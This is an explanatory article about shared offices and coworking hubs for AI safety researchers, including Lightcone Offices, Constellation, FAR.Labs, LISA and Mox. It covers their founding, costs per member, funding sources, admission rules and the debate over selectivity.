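# Shared offices and coworking hubs for AI safety researchers

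## What these spaces are and who works in them

A hub for AI safety research is a workplace shared by people from several organisations, or from none, who work on that subject. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. Charities and research groups have opened hubs since 2018, most of them in Berkeley, California, and a few in Britain. The people who work in them are staff of small research groups, participants in training programmes that last weeks or months, visitors, and independent researchers, who live on grants or savings and have no employer and usually no supervisor.

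Independent research is common in this field partly because there are more trained people than jobs. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), say the worst bottleneck on the path from talented newcomer to productive researcher comes late, when people finish a relevant doctorate or MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, and find few openings in universities or existing safety groups. The field also has no settled framework, so many lines of research have no company team or university laboratory behind them, and a person who wants to pursue one may have to do it on a grant. Visas, partners and family also keep many people from moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the work is.

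Hubs try to supply most of what an employer gives a researcher besides a salary. LISA provides a desk with a monitor at any hour, lunch and dinner, meeting rooms, phone booths, and help with immigration and accommodation. When they announced the centre, Fox and colleagues also promised fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives grants for a project that has no legal entity of its own. They said they would also act as employer of record, which means putting people on the payroll without necessarily directing their work.

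The meals are also meant to get researchers talking. Redwood Research, a Berkeley group that works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), advertised for a sous chef when it recruited staff for its hub, Constellation. Constellation publishes an endorsement from Jaime Sevilla, director of the forecasting group Epoch AI, who says every lunch there starts discussions about AI's future. Hubs also provide colleagues who follow the work, which an ordinary landlord can't. Fox and colleagues give the examples of someone who can help install a package for PyTorch, the software library in which much machine learning is written, and someone who will spend ten minutes looking for flaws in a new idea about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Hubs hope that experienced researchers will give advice in the same way to people they have no formal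 duty to supervise.

### Four forms

The simplest kind of space is the coworking office, where an operator rents the floor, stocks the kitchen and leaves members to their own projects. The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley worked like this. Lightcone, which operated them, also runs LessWrong, the central website of the rationalist community, a group concerned with clear reasoning and risk from AI. Ben Pace, one of the two people who explained the offices' closure to members, wrote that an office commits its operator to "offer a basic resource and then to get out of people's way". FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. Individual researchers also worked there, as did MATS participants, who came for two and a half months.

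FAR.Labs, also in Berkeley, is a coworking office run by the research group FAR AI and weighted more towards organisations. Most of its members came from four anchor organisations, meaning groups that rent many desks at once. When FAR AI opened applications to outsiders in late 2023, it wanted one to three more organisations and only "perhaps a handful" of independent members. Independent researchers were a minority at FAR.Labs, though they figure prominently in the case for hubs.

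A research centre offers training programmes as well as desks, and its operator has more say in what happens in the building. Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship, which pairs new researchers with senior advisers, and a visiting fellowship of three to six months for people already working full time on safety. It also houses new organisations in an incubator. According to its staff list, its staff support fellowships belonging to the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. They also arrange visits where senior decision-makers learn about risks from AI. When Redwood ran Constellation, it described the space more narrowly, as an office for sharing knowledge between organisations concerned with the long-run future.

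LISA mostly hosts programmes that other people run. Its strategy overview lists MATS, LASR Labs, ARENA, PIBBSS and Pivotal, alongside small organisations such as Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact. Many individuals there have an employer or university elsewhere and work remotely, including people affiliated with Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London and Anthropic. LISA calls its long-term members "residents", though they do not live there. Fox and colleagues planned a year-long research fellowship that comes close to supervision, in which fellows would meet LISA's research director every two weeks and report progress every three months.

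People live on site at CEEALAR, in the English seaside town of Blackpool. It began as the EA Hotel, named after effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many hub founders, funders and members came from that movement. A residence covers the cost of housing as well as a desk, and housing is usually the larger expense for someone living on savings.

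Event venues are the loosest form of shared space. They may keep a few desks, but most users come for a conference or a course and then leave, so there is no settled membership as in an office. Lightcone Infrastructure owns Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings in Berkeley. In *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, it offered space at a price per person per day, with better rates for projects it considered good for the world.

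Few hubs fit one form neatly. Lighthaven has housed MATS for weeks at a time, and during those weeks it resembles a research centre. Mox, in San Francisco, combines nearly all the forms. Mox reports that in its first year it had individual members, 15 private offices and 377 events, and supported five residencies, including a fellowship for cross-disciplinary safety research and two batches of a start-up accelerator. It only loosely fits the definition of a hub, because its tenants also include an animal welfare group and a company building a preschool for robots.

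### When they opened, and which remain

| Opened | Hub | City | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EA Hotel, later CEEALAR | Blackpool | Greg Colbourn |
| August 2021 | Lightcone Offices | Berkeley | Lightcone |
| 2021 or early 2022 | Constellation | Berkeley | Redwood Research |
| March 2023 | FAR.Labs | Berkeley | FAR AI |
| September 2023 | LISA | London | Fox and colleagues |
| September 2023 | Lighthaven (general bookings) | Berkeley | Lightcone Infrastructure |
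| February 2025 | Mox | San Francisco | Austin Chen |

Constellation's date is a range because its founders do not seem to have announced an opening. Redwood started in 2021, and Redwood Research (2022), a recruitment notice with a deadline of 13 May, already described a working office used by people from the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Good Ventures' *Constellation* (2023) records a grant towards the office in May of that year, notes that some Open Philanthropy staff worked there, and still calls Constellation a project of Redwood. Nate Thomas, who co-founded Redwood and led it for two years, later became Constellation's chief executive, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Constellation now belongs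 to an independent non-profit, the Constellation Institute, with Nicole Ross as interim chief executive.

The Lightcone Offices closed on 24 March 2023, after Lightcone, their operator, lost confidence in the wider movement they served. FAR AI, one of the three groups losing their main office, opened its own shared office, FAR.Labs, the same month. Lightcone had planned to move its office to the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, but turned that site into Lighthaven instead.

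Mox grew out of a complaint that the region's AI safety hubs were all in Berkeley. In *Fundraising for Mox*, Austin Chen, of the charitable funding platform Manifund, asked why this was so when so much important work on AI happens in San Francisco. He put the question to leaders at Constellation, Lighthaven, FAR Labs and Open Philanthropy, who agreed that a San Francisco hub made sense but hoped someone else would start one.

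Constellation, LISA, Lighthaven and Mox all show signs of activity in 2026. Constellation recruited for a new three-month residency due to begin that summer. LASR Labs told applicants for its summer 2026 programme that they would work full time from LISA, and the Charity Commission's register page for LISA's charity, *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, lists a trustee who joined on 19 March 2026. The evidence for Lighthaven is thinner, consisting of a Longterm Wiki summary of the venue's website as of March 2026. FAR.Labs continues to offer free short visits and paid membership. Mox is the least secure. In early 2026 it had only enough money to operate for a few months, but it met a fundraising goal in March and expected its income to cover its running costs by the end of the year.

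There are few newer hubs elsewhere. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, scheduled the public launch of an AI "node" in Berlin for 1 April 2026. The node is in an existing shared office building, offers on-site private computing, and covers AI for science as well as AI safety.

### The case for hubs, as LISA makes it

Fox and colleagues, who were LISA's founders and staff, argued for a hub in the same post in which they asked for members and funders. LISA's advisory board consisted of people from the organisations that used the building. This doesn't discredit the argument, but it means nobody outside this group had tested it. The argument consists of several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

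The post's premise is that jobs are scarce, but it gives no figures, only the observation that many strong MATS graduates struggle to find a place. LASR Labs, which trains people inside LISA, reports that 90 per cent of its past participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Both claims can be true, because LASR Labs picks its participants carefully and was writing later, when the field may have had more jobs to fill, and its figure could include people working on grants without an employer. Still, the figure suggests that the shortage does not affect everyone who finishes a programme equally.

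Fox and colleagues' central claim, stated in a single sentence without data, is that researchers working alone are less productive. This is plausible, but comparing lone and employed researchers would not prove it, because employers hire people who already look productive. From this claim they conclude, a little surprisingly, that priority should go to people who already have mentors or collaborators, or an exceptional record. People with no contacts, who are worst placed by the paper's own reasoning, would then find it hardest to get in. There is some supporting testimony in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, where Henry Sleight, writing on behalf of MATS, reports that its participants commented on their increased productivity in the office. These are second-hand impressions, and Sleight sat on LISA's advisory board.

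Oliver Habryka, who founded the Lightcone Offices, gave a contrary account in October 2022. He wrote that many alignment researchers he had talked to found it hard to think clearly in their social environment, and that some did better once they got away from Berkeley, though he did not know whether evidence supported this. Both accounts could be accurate, since a hub can relieve isolation and also create pressure to think alike. Fox and colleagues acknowledge the risk of groupthink and promise to guard against it by admitting people with a wide range of research agendas.

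Fox and colleagues argue that finding a co-founder, a first employee or a research partner is hard for anyone who does not already know many people in the field. They give no examples, but the testimonials contain a few. Sleight mentions one MATS participant who took a job at an organisation based in LISA, and several who began projects with LISA members they had not, as far as he knew, worked with closely before. Joseph Miller, a research engineer at FAR AI, recalls in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that he could put questions directly to someone whose paper he was trying to extend. These examples show that a shared building can lead to useful meetings, but not how often it does, or how many of those meetings would have come about by email.

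The complaint about administration is easier to accept at face value. A researcher who wants to receive a grant as an organisation must first create one, and the legal work takes time away from research. Fiscal sponsorship removes much of this burden. A hub might offer that service, but the complaint doesn't justify a shared office, because a sponsor can handle grants for people it never meets.

Fox and colleagues also argue that regular offices suit the work badly. Besides the PyTorch and interpretability examples, they mention security, since strangers should not overhear some research conversations. They add that no other office in London admitted only AI safety professionals, which shows that the service was new but not how much people needed it. The security argument is weaker than it looks, because a hub keeps out the general public but seats people from many organisations together,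 and some of them may need to keep information from each other.

The post supports its point about recognition with a concrete example. Small groups struggle to attract speakers or fill a workshop, whereas LISA had already hosted Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Neel Nanda and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind. This is decent evidence that a hub can draw prominent people, but it doesn't show whether the talks improved anyone's research.

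Fox and colleagues consider the objection that if a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, companies will hire those few and leave a hub with the rest. They reply that many research agendas are not pursued in industry, that strong researchers also have lucrative offers outside safety and need an attractive workplace to keep them in the field, and that helping members get company jobs is part of the mission anyway. On the last point, they note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Safety Institute had all hired people from LISA. They do not say how many, or estimate how many of those people the same employers would have hired had LISA never opened.

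## What the offices cost and how many people used them

The most detailed spending record for any of these hubs covers the Lightcone Offices. Lightcone published it only when it was closing them. Each month it paid $70,000 in rent, about $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors. It guessed that its own staff's time cost another $6,250 a month ($75,000 a year), for a total of $116,250 a month. Lightcone said the project lasted a year and a half, which at that rate comes to about $2.09 million.

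A reader calculated the same total in the comments under the post. The reader's table also gives a monthly figure of $185,000, which is wrong because it combines a full year of staff time with one month of the other costs.

Oliver Habryka replied that even $2.1 million was too low. Lightcone had rented two floors for five or six months, at closer to $140,000 a month, and had spent more on food in that period, so he guessed the total was nearer $3 million. The second floor adds $350,000 to $420,000 in rent, which brings the total to only about $2.7 million even if the food bill also doubled. Some of the remaining gap may come from the offices being open for nineteen or twenty months rather than eighteen, and some from furniture, which Lightcone had left off its published list. Habryka put furniture at about $136,000 and expected to reuse roughly half of it. His $3 million is a reasonable round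 number, but he gave it in a comment thread while he was still preparing the accounts for 2022.

Grants paid for most of this. Habryka named Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, in 2022, the Future Fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November.

Lightcone estimated that its rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be. It began in a WeWork, a serviced office rented on short terms, to find out whether people would use an office at all, and had it running in three weeks. An ordinary lease would have taken longer to sign and committed it for one or two years. Lightcone then spent about a year deciding where to move long term, and for much of that time it wanted to be able to leave within two months. If that estimate is right, a third of the rent, or about $23,000 a month on one floor, paid for this flexibility. That seems a sensible expense for testing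 demand, but less so for a further year of indecision, and a hub with a settled future could expect to run for less.

### How many people came

Lightcone's door system recorded how many different keycard holders came in each week, and Lightcone published the 2022 counts as a graph. Members often brought guests, who had no keycards, so Lightcone thought the actual number of people coming in was 30 to 50 per cent higher. It also estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices since they opened, including guests, people at parties and everyone who came outside the period on the graph. About two years later, Lightcone's founder wrote that roughly 100 or more people had had near-permanent access.

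The cost per member should be based on the figure of 100, since someone who came to one party did not cost as much as a daily user. Dividing $116,250 by 100 gives about $1,160 per member per month. Dividing $3 million by 100 members and eighteen months gives about $1,670 per month, or $20,000 a year. Both results assume that the offices had 100 members throughout, and that a member who came once a week cost as much as one who came daily. The offices presumably took some time to fill, which would raise the true cost per member. But Habryka wrote "~100+", and any members above 100 would lower it, as would counting twenty months instead of eighteen. Dividing the same $3 million among everyone who ever visited gives about $5,500 per person over the life of the offices, but this counts a party guest the same as someone who worked there for a year.

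The attendance figures show that people wanted to be in the building, at least when it was free, but they are a poor guide to what people got out of it. Lightcone's Ben Pace already had a year of keycard data when, shortly before announcing the closure, he interviewed the heads of the three organisations based there and 13 other people for about 45 minutes each. He learned of several good effects that he had not known about.

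### FAR.Labs and LISA

FAR.Labs opened in March 2023. Some six months later it had about 30 members, and FAR AI was aiming for 40 to 50. FAR.Labs had 40 active members by that December, according to an overview by FAR AI (2023). FAR AI gave the number as over 40 in a 2025 job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, so membership seems to have grown little in those two years.

FAR AI wrote in 2023 that FAR.Labs ran "at cost/a slight loss" and that it wanted members to support the space fully, but the grants suggest a larger shortfall. Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $280,000 for FAR.Labs, apparently the support Open Philanthropy gave when the hub opened. It also lists a later grant of $1.7 million over three years, made in 2024 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Spread evenly, the larger grant comes to about $47,000 a month, or $1,180 for each of 40 members.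 That is about the lower estimate of Lightcone's total spending per member, and FAR.Labs members also pay fees.

This could fit with a slight loss in two ways. FAR AI may have been counting grants as income when it said it was nearly breaking even, or the later grant may pay for more than desks, since FAR AI planned to add training and other programmes for members and outsiders in 2024. Staff are a substantial cost in either case. FAR AI offered $90,000 to $125,000 a year for the manager's job, which is $190 to $260 a month for each of 40 members, and the manager works alongside a community manager.

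In an appeal on Manifund, LISA offered funders three versions of a budget, which show planned rather than actual spending. The basic version, at $1.22 million a year, covered staff wages and minimal office functions for up to 120 researchers, which LISA presented as about $10,000 per researcher. Adding subsidised space for individuals and new organisations raised the budget to $2.28 million, or $19,000 for each of the 120 places. The full version cost $3.74 million and included ten research fellows at about $100,000 each. The fellows account for about $1 million of the last increase, and LISA did not itemise the remaining $460,000 or so in the appeal.

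The $10,000 figure probably understates the cost of a place at LISA. If subsidising desks takes another $1.06 million a year, the basic budget presumably relies on members to pay for much of the space themselves. All three budgets are also based on a full building, and any empty desks would raise the cost per occupied desk.

Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme that Lightcone ran, paid for LISA's first six months. Open Philanthropy's earliest grant to LISA seems to have been $237,000 for general support, in November 2023. It then gave £563,600 (about $739,000) in July 2024, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI*, and £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) in March 2025, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). It gave another £640,000 (about $821,000) over two years specifically for the coworking space. The four grants total about $3.4 million.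 The largest would cover roughly 70 per cent of LISA's middle budget for one year.

LISA's early accounts give little detail on how it spent this money. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a summary of the company's filings, lists net assets of about £303,000 on 30 June 2024 but only about £26,000 in cash. At the rate of the basic budget, that cash would have lasted about ten days, though LISA was probably spending less than that at the time and its next grant came in July. The summary doesn't include turnover. LISA registered as a charity in January 2025, and that September its entry on the Charity Commission's public register, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, still had no financial history. When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it had five full-time staff and housed individual researchers from more than 50 other organisations. It wanted the new chief executive to find more donors and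 develop other sources of revenue, a sensible aim because it relies heavily on one funder.

### Mox, Constellation and a rough comparison

Mox's published price is $800 a month for a desk with a monitor, access at any hour, meeting rooms and subsidised meals. Lightcone spent about the same per member without food, roughly $810 a month on the lower estimate. The $800 may not cover the cost of a desk at Mox, which still depended on donations in early 2026. *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), the founders' January application to Open Philanthropy, gives the membership they planned for. Austin Chen reported more than 40 members after a trial opening in February.

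Constellation's costs are harder to isolate because Redwood, a research organisation, included the rent and meals in its own budget while it ran the office.

| Hub | Amount | People | Per person per month | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | $116,250 a month | 100 | $1,160 | Spending on one floor |
| Lightcone Offices | $3 million over 18 months | 100 | $1,670 | Founder's estimate of all spending |
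| LISA, basic budget | $1.22 million a year | 120 | $850 | Plan, probably before most desk costs |
| LISA, middle budget | $2.28 million a year | 120 | $1,580 | Plan, with subsidised desks |
| FAR.Labs | $1.7 million over 3 years | 40 | $1,180 | Grant only, without members' fees |
| Mox | $800 a month | 1 | $800 | Price of a desk |

LISA's middle budget and Lightcone's spending are the most comparable figures, since both include staff, space and meals. They are also similar in size, which suggests that a serviced and catered office for researchers in an expensive city costs between $1,000 and $2,000 per person per month.

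### Who pays

Lightcone relied on grants and gave its members free desks and meals. This is the easiest arrangement for an independent researcher living on savings, who might otherwise stay at home. But the operator can't tell from attendance whether members would have given up anything to be there, and Habryka later came to think that free desks distort people's incentives.

FAR.Labs and LISA charge their long-term members and use grants to cover the rest of their costs. FAR.Labs sets its membership prices to cover operating costs, according to *Programs*, FAR AI's description of the hub. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that LISA's rates vary with people's circumstances and that those who cannot pay should get in touch anyway. An organisation that pays for desks has at least decided that they are worth the money to it, but how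 much this shows about their value depends on the size of the subsidy, and neither operator gives its rates in these sources.

Fees also bring in less new money than they seem to, because many of the people paying them are funded by grants. FAR AI, for instance, also received $1.8 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2024 for events and other work to build the field. If an organisation with that kind of funding rents desks in a hub that Open Philanthropy also supports, Open Philanthropy pays through both the hub and the tenant. Charging still lets the tenant decide whether to spend the money on desks or on something else.

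Short visits are usually free even where membership isn't. FAR.Labs takes visitors for up to four weeks without charge, and LISA hosts a limited number. Mox lets staff of partner organisations, including MIRI and Redwood, work there free twice a month. A visitor at a spare desk costs the operator little more than lunch, so free visits are a cheap way to bring in people from other cities, though they do little for someone who needs a place to work all year.

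When the Lightcone Offices closed, Pace offered to introduce members to WeWork, where private offices cost $1,000 to $6,000 a month depending on the number of desks. FAR AI instead opened its own shared office, which is some evidence that it valued having other safety researchers in the building, although it had a grant and did not pay the full cost itself.

### Desks or researchers

A funder could spend the same money on salaries. LISA's figure for a research fellow is about $100,000 a year. At Lightcone's higher estimate of $20,000 a year per desk, five desks cost roughly as much as one more researcher, so the desks were the better purchase only if they raised their users' output by more than a fifth on average. At $10,000 a desk, the threshold falls to a tenth. This comparison somewhat understates the hubs' value, because members would have needed somewhere to work anyway, and because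 it assumes that another researcher of the same quality is waiting for a grant.

Prices and headcounts are enough to set that threshold, but whether a hub reached it depends on what its members would have produced elsewhere, and no operator has published an estimate of that. LISA's funding appeal listed five papers whose authors included people working mainly from its offices. One of them, *The Reversal Curse*, reports that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". All five came out in September or October 2023, within weeks of LISA's opening, so their authors must have done most of the work before they moved in.

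## How the offices chose their members

Operators picked only some of their members themselves. Most members of FAR.Labs got a desk because they worked for an anchor organisation. MATS chose the participants who worked from the Lightcone Offices, and the training programmes inside LISA run their own admissions. The operators' own admission rules mattered most to organisations looking for space and to people applying alone, including independent researchers. Researchers with no colleagues may gain the most from a shared office, but operators know the least about them.

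### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone's staff gave the frankest account of how they chose people, perhaps because they were explaining why they no longer wanted to run an office. In messages Lightcone published, Ben Pace listed three criteria that decided much of who got in. The team invited people whose work on reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) it respected or was excited about. It also invited people and organisations in good standing in the EA movement, along with their employees and affiliates. Signs of good standing included widely read research and major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. The team kept out people it thought many others would find repellent to work beside, and people who had broken important norms, for instance by lying or committing sexual assault.

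Pace wrote in January 2023 that he had chosen members mainly for their good standing over the previous twelve months. Standing is easy to check, but an organisation that gains it from a grant passes it on to everyone it employs, so someone could get a desk without anyone at Lightcone having formed a view of their work. Pace thought the office was increasingly admitting people who, as far as he knew, had done no great work and were not there because they cared about ethics. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about a piece of research or trying to find out how the field handed out rewards, since they asked much the same questions either way. Pace wrote down these impressions after agreeing to close the office, but they carry some weight because he was criticising his own choices.

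His rule for exclusion covered two different groups. Excluding someone who has lied or assaulted a colleague protects the other members. Excluding someone who lacks basic social skills, or whom many people find scary, may protect them too, but often it only makes the place more comfortable.

Oliver Habryka already regretted some of these exclusions by October 2022, when he wrote that he had given in to strong social pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people" and that this was probably a terrible mistake. He feared the offices had entrenched a social hierarchy with little connection to anything he valued. He also worried about being left out of some inner circle himself, although he had founded one of the two offices he blamed for the problem (the other was Constellation).

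Habryka gave no names or numbers, so nobody can tell whether the people he turned away would have done good research or made other members leave. But operators probably exclude too many awkward people, because members who feel uneasy can complain over lunch, while anyone already excluded isn't there to respond.

Pace's doubts about who was admitted contributed to the closure, and he wanted a "far more discerning boundary" around whatever he built next. He would also have liked to know people better before investing in them. He thought a four-day workshop, where his team could think alongside MATS participants, would have been a better way to choose a smaller number of them for further support.

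### LISA

Fox and colleagues promised a rigorous process that would test applicants for alignment with LISA's mission, existing research competence and cultural fit. LISA's staff judge applications together with the advisory board, so the heads of existing tenants, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, have a say in who joins. They draw on experience of choosing mentors and participants for MATS, and ask for references from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers where an applicant has any. Most residents need either a track record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, as well as evidence of humility and curiosity. The founders don't define cultural fit, but humility and curiosity may be most of what they mean by it.

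Tenants are well placed to judge research, and they have to share the office with whoever they let in. They also have an interest in admitting people they might hire or work with, and LISA set up the board partly so that member organisations would feel heard and stay. A newcomer whose research competes with a tenant's, or seems pointless to all of them, has no obvious advocate. LISA's commitment to a wide range of research agendas is supposed to counter this, but the same people have to carry it out.

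LISA at first chose residents less formally than it planned to. When the founders described the process, they had advertised the office only by word of mouth, so the first residents presumably came through people who already knew the founders or the tenants. Several were independent researchers with funding. LISA did not intend membership to be permanent, and planned to review residents' impact routinely and check that it was still the best place for them.

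### Constellation

Constellation offers more ways to get in than any other hub, and it lists them in *Programs*. Research teams and individuals can have ongoing access to the building if they are "established individuals and organizations in our network" whose work fits Constellation's mission and benefits from being near that network. Everyone else comes through a fellowship, a residency, the incubator or a short visit. Ongoing access is the most permanent kind and the hardest for a stranger to get, because it requires being in the network and much of the network meets in the building.

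Constellation also accepts membership applications. The duties in its advertisement for an entry-level job, *Program Coordinator (UX)*, included helping to evaluate these applications for "fit and theory of change". A theory of change is an account of how someone's work would lead to the result they want. Both criteria leave a lot to the evaluator's judgement.

The Visiting Fellowship has a simpler test. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, anyone working full time on AI safety should apply. An independent researcher living on savings could meet this test, but someone who does safety research in the evenings after another job could not. Outsiders can recommend candidates by email. Constellation takes a new cohort each quarter, and nobody may stay for more than six months in any two years. It covers travel, housing and meals but doesn't pay a stipend, though it may arrange a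 paid residency or help find funding for people who need it.

The Astra Fellowship requires the least experience of these routes. Applicants to its technical stream need strong Python, initiative, the ability to learn quickly, and a basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Publications are optional. Constellation screens the written applications, then gives a coding test and checks references, then gives longer work tests, and finally interviews the remaining applicants. Applicants must supply at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include one from its own network when possible.

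Constellation asked more of applicants to Astra's strategy and governance stream. It planned to choose fellows from roughly three groups: people with several years of full-time work in the field, juniors who could show strategic thinking through research samples or a mentor's endorsement, and mid-career professionals from areas such as law or national security who had already had meaningful exposure to AI safety. Only those with several years in the field could apply to work without a mentor. In the wider field, by contrast, newcomers often work alone because nobody has hired them.

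The number of places is easier to find than the number of applicants. In October 2023 Constellation announced about 20 places for visiting researchers and about 20 for Astra fellows. It also runs the newer Generator Residency with Kairos, an organisation that runs AI safety talent programmes. The residency is for generalists, meaning people who manage programmes, run operations or start organisations, and it took 27 people in summer 2026, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. A comment under the residency's announcement, *AI safety’s biggest talent gap isn’t researchers*, describes outreach aimed "very intensely" at organisers of EA and AI safety groups, so people with no connection to those groups were less likely to hear of it.

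These figures don't include an acceptance rate. The nearest comparison is MATS. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and admission is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's.

### FAR.Labs, Mox and Arcadia

In *Programs*, FAR AI welcomes individuals and organisations committed to "trustworthy & secure AI", and it mentions independent researchers looking for a supportive community. This written rule affected membership less than the order in which FAR.Labs filled up, because the anchor organisations were there before FAR AI invited outsiders to apply.

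Mox chooses some of its guests by their employer. Staff of partner organisations count as full members on the days they visit, so they can use the meeting rooms and attend members' events. Mox also considers their applications for ordinary membership sooner. Partner staff have to ask their own organisation about access. Independent researchers can't do this, but Mox invites AI safety researchers visiting from other cities to write in directly.

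Arcadia Impact, a London group whose events introduce students and young professionals to AI safety, also runs an office. Most of its users work independently or are the only person there from their organisation, while LISA hosts organisations and training programmes. Arcadia's office is also for people working on subjects other than AI safety. Its staff expected the two offices to accept some of the same people, and a small number had signed up to both.

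### A researcher nobody knows

To see how these rules work together, suppose a programmer in Manchester leaves her job and lives on her savings for six months while she studies interpretability. She has notes and some code but no publications or supervisor, and she knows no one in the field. Her former manager would confirm that she writes good Python.

| Route | Does she meet the rule? | What it would give her |
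|---|---|---|
| LISA, long-term resident | Probably not: no track record, and no referee who knows her research | A desk, at a negotiable price |
| LISA, short visit | Possibly, though places are limited | A short stay, free |
| Constellation, ongoing access | No: she is neither established nor in the network | A long-term place |
| Constellation, Visiting Fellowship | Yes, if she works full time on safety | Three to six months, with housing and meals |
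| Constellation, Astra technical stream | Yes on skills, less clearly on references | About five months, a mentor and $8,400 a month |
| FAR.Labs, visit | Yes, on paper | Up to four weeks, free |
| FAR.Labs, membership | Yes, on paper, if she can pay | A desk for longer |
| Mox, guest | No, unless she writes in as a visitor | Two free days a month for partners' staff |
| Mox, membership | Possibly | A desk for $800 a month |
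| Arcadia's office | Possibly | Space among other individuals |

She has more options than the hubs' reputation for being closed to outsiders suggests. But the table shows only whether she meets the minimum requirements, and she would be competing with people who have publications and friends there. The long-term places also cost money, about $9,600 a year at Mox, and she may not be able to get a grant to cover it. FAR AI has its own fund for academics and independent researchers, but it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record, because it has little capacity to evaluate anyone else.

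Astra is probably her best chance, because its coding and work tests let her show ability that no referee has seen. If she gets in, she will no longer work unsupervised, because she will meet a senior adviser and a research manager every week. The training programmes at LISA could also help her. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by stage, with BlueDot's introductory course as an easy start and ARENA and LASR Labs as a next step for people with some background. She could work at LISA during ARENA or LASR Labs, meet someone able to judge her research, and then apply for her own desk with a reference.

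For independent researchers, the most damaging rules are those about who can vouch for them. The referees LISA mentions are MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers, all of whom would normally have supervised the applicant in some way. Constellation prefers a referee from its own network, and Lightcone relied heavily on standing. An independent researcher who has published a good paper can get round most of these rules. One who has published nothing may be just as able, but has to enter a programme first, or go somewhere like CEEALAR, which had a low bar for residents.

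LISA's rule leaves some room for applicants without a track record, since the founders wrote that they would "predominantly" admit people with one. They gave no figures for how often LISA makes exceptions, so it is unclear how strict the rule is in practice.

### The argument over selectivity

LISA prefers people with mentors or collaborators on the grounds that lone researchers are less productive, but that could equally be a reason to give lone researchers the desks. In an invented example, a well-connected researcher produces 10 units of useful work a year at home and 11 in a hub, while a lone researcher produces 2 at home and 5 in a hub. Choosing by track record would favour the connected researcher, though the desk adds three times as much to the lone researcher's work.

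A better defence of LISA's rule is that members also affect each other's work. If the connected researcher's advice adds half a unit a year to the work of each of six colleagues, her presence adds 4 units in total, and she becomes the better choice. A hub needs some people like her, or the newcomers will have nobody to learn from. But the argument gets weaker with each additional experienced member, because fewer newcomers are left to advise. It supports a mixture, but not obviously a rule that requires a track record from nearly everyone.

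Strict selection may also help members trust each other. They discuss unfinished results more freely when someone they know has vouched for the others. References help with this more than coding tests, which don't measure discretion. But a trusted member can still have conflicting interests. When Redwood ran Constellation, the office housed staff from both OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, according to *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, a series by anonymous writers including two technical AI safety researchers. Even with strict entry rules, members would still have had to judge what they could safely say in front of both a major funder and an AI company.

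Vetting strangers also takes time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for his own team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows. He was recruiting for a research team, though, where a bad choice does more harm than in an office. A hub can try out a stranger for a few weeks, as FAR.Labs' free visits allow, and mainly has to provide some lunches and a spare desk. This is close to the workshop that Pace wished he had run, and it would suit the programmer from Manchester better than asking for references she can't get.

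Critics of strict selection worry that it leaves researchers talking mostly to one another. An article in Transformer argues that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, people can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate. One of its examples is the rush into mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The article covers the whole field and doesn't compare researchers in hubs with researchers elsewhere, so it can't show that shared offices caused any of this. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the funders the article discusses, which if anything makes the criticism a little more persuasive.

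Hubs can respond by admitting people with different research agendas, as LISA promises to. This works only as far as the selectors can recognise good work in agendas they don't share. References from existing mentors also tend to bring in people who think like those mentors.

Dependence on funders is a more specific problem. Under Pace's rule, a large grant from Open Philanthropy, which also helped to pay for the office, counted as a reason to give someone a desk. A single funding decision could therefore determine whether a researcher had a salary, a workplace and the company of other people with grants. A grant is evidence that somebody has examined the work, which helps a small operator that can't examine everything itself. But it reflects a single judgement, and Lightcone's reliance on FTX as a sign of good standing shows how badly trusting such evidence can turn out.

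Programmes can also concentrate judgement in a few people. Many of Astra's strategy and governance mentors work at grantmaking organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which may help fellows understand funding but also gives funders an early influence on what newcomers consider important. In the winter of 2023–24, Astra and MATS shared four mentors: Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans. An applicant who failed to interest these four at one programme had a somewhat poorer chance at the other than if the programmes had shared no mentors.

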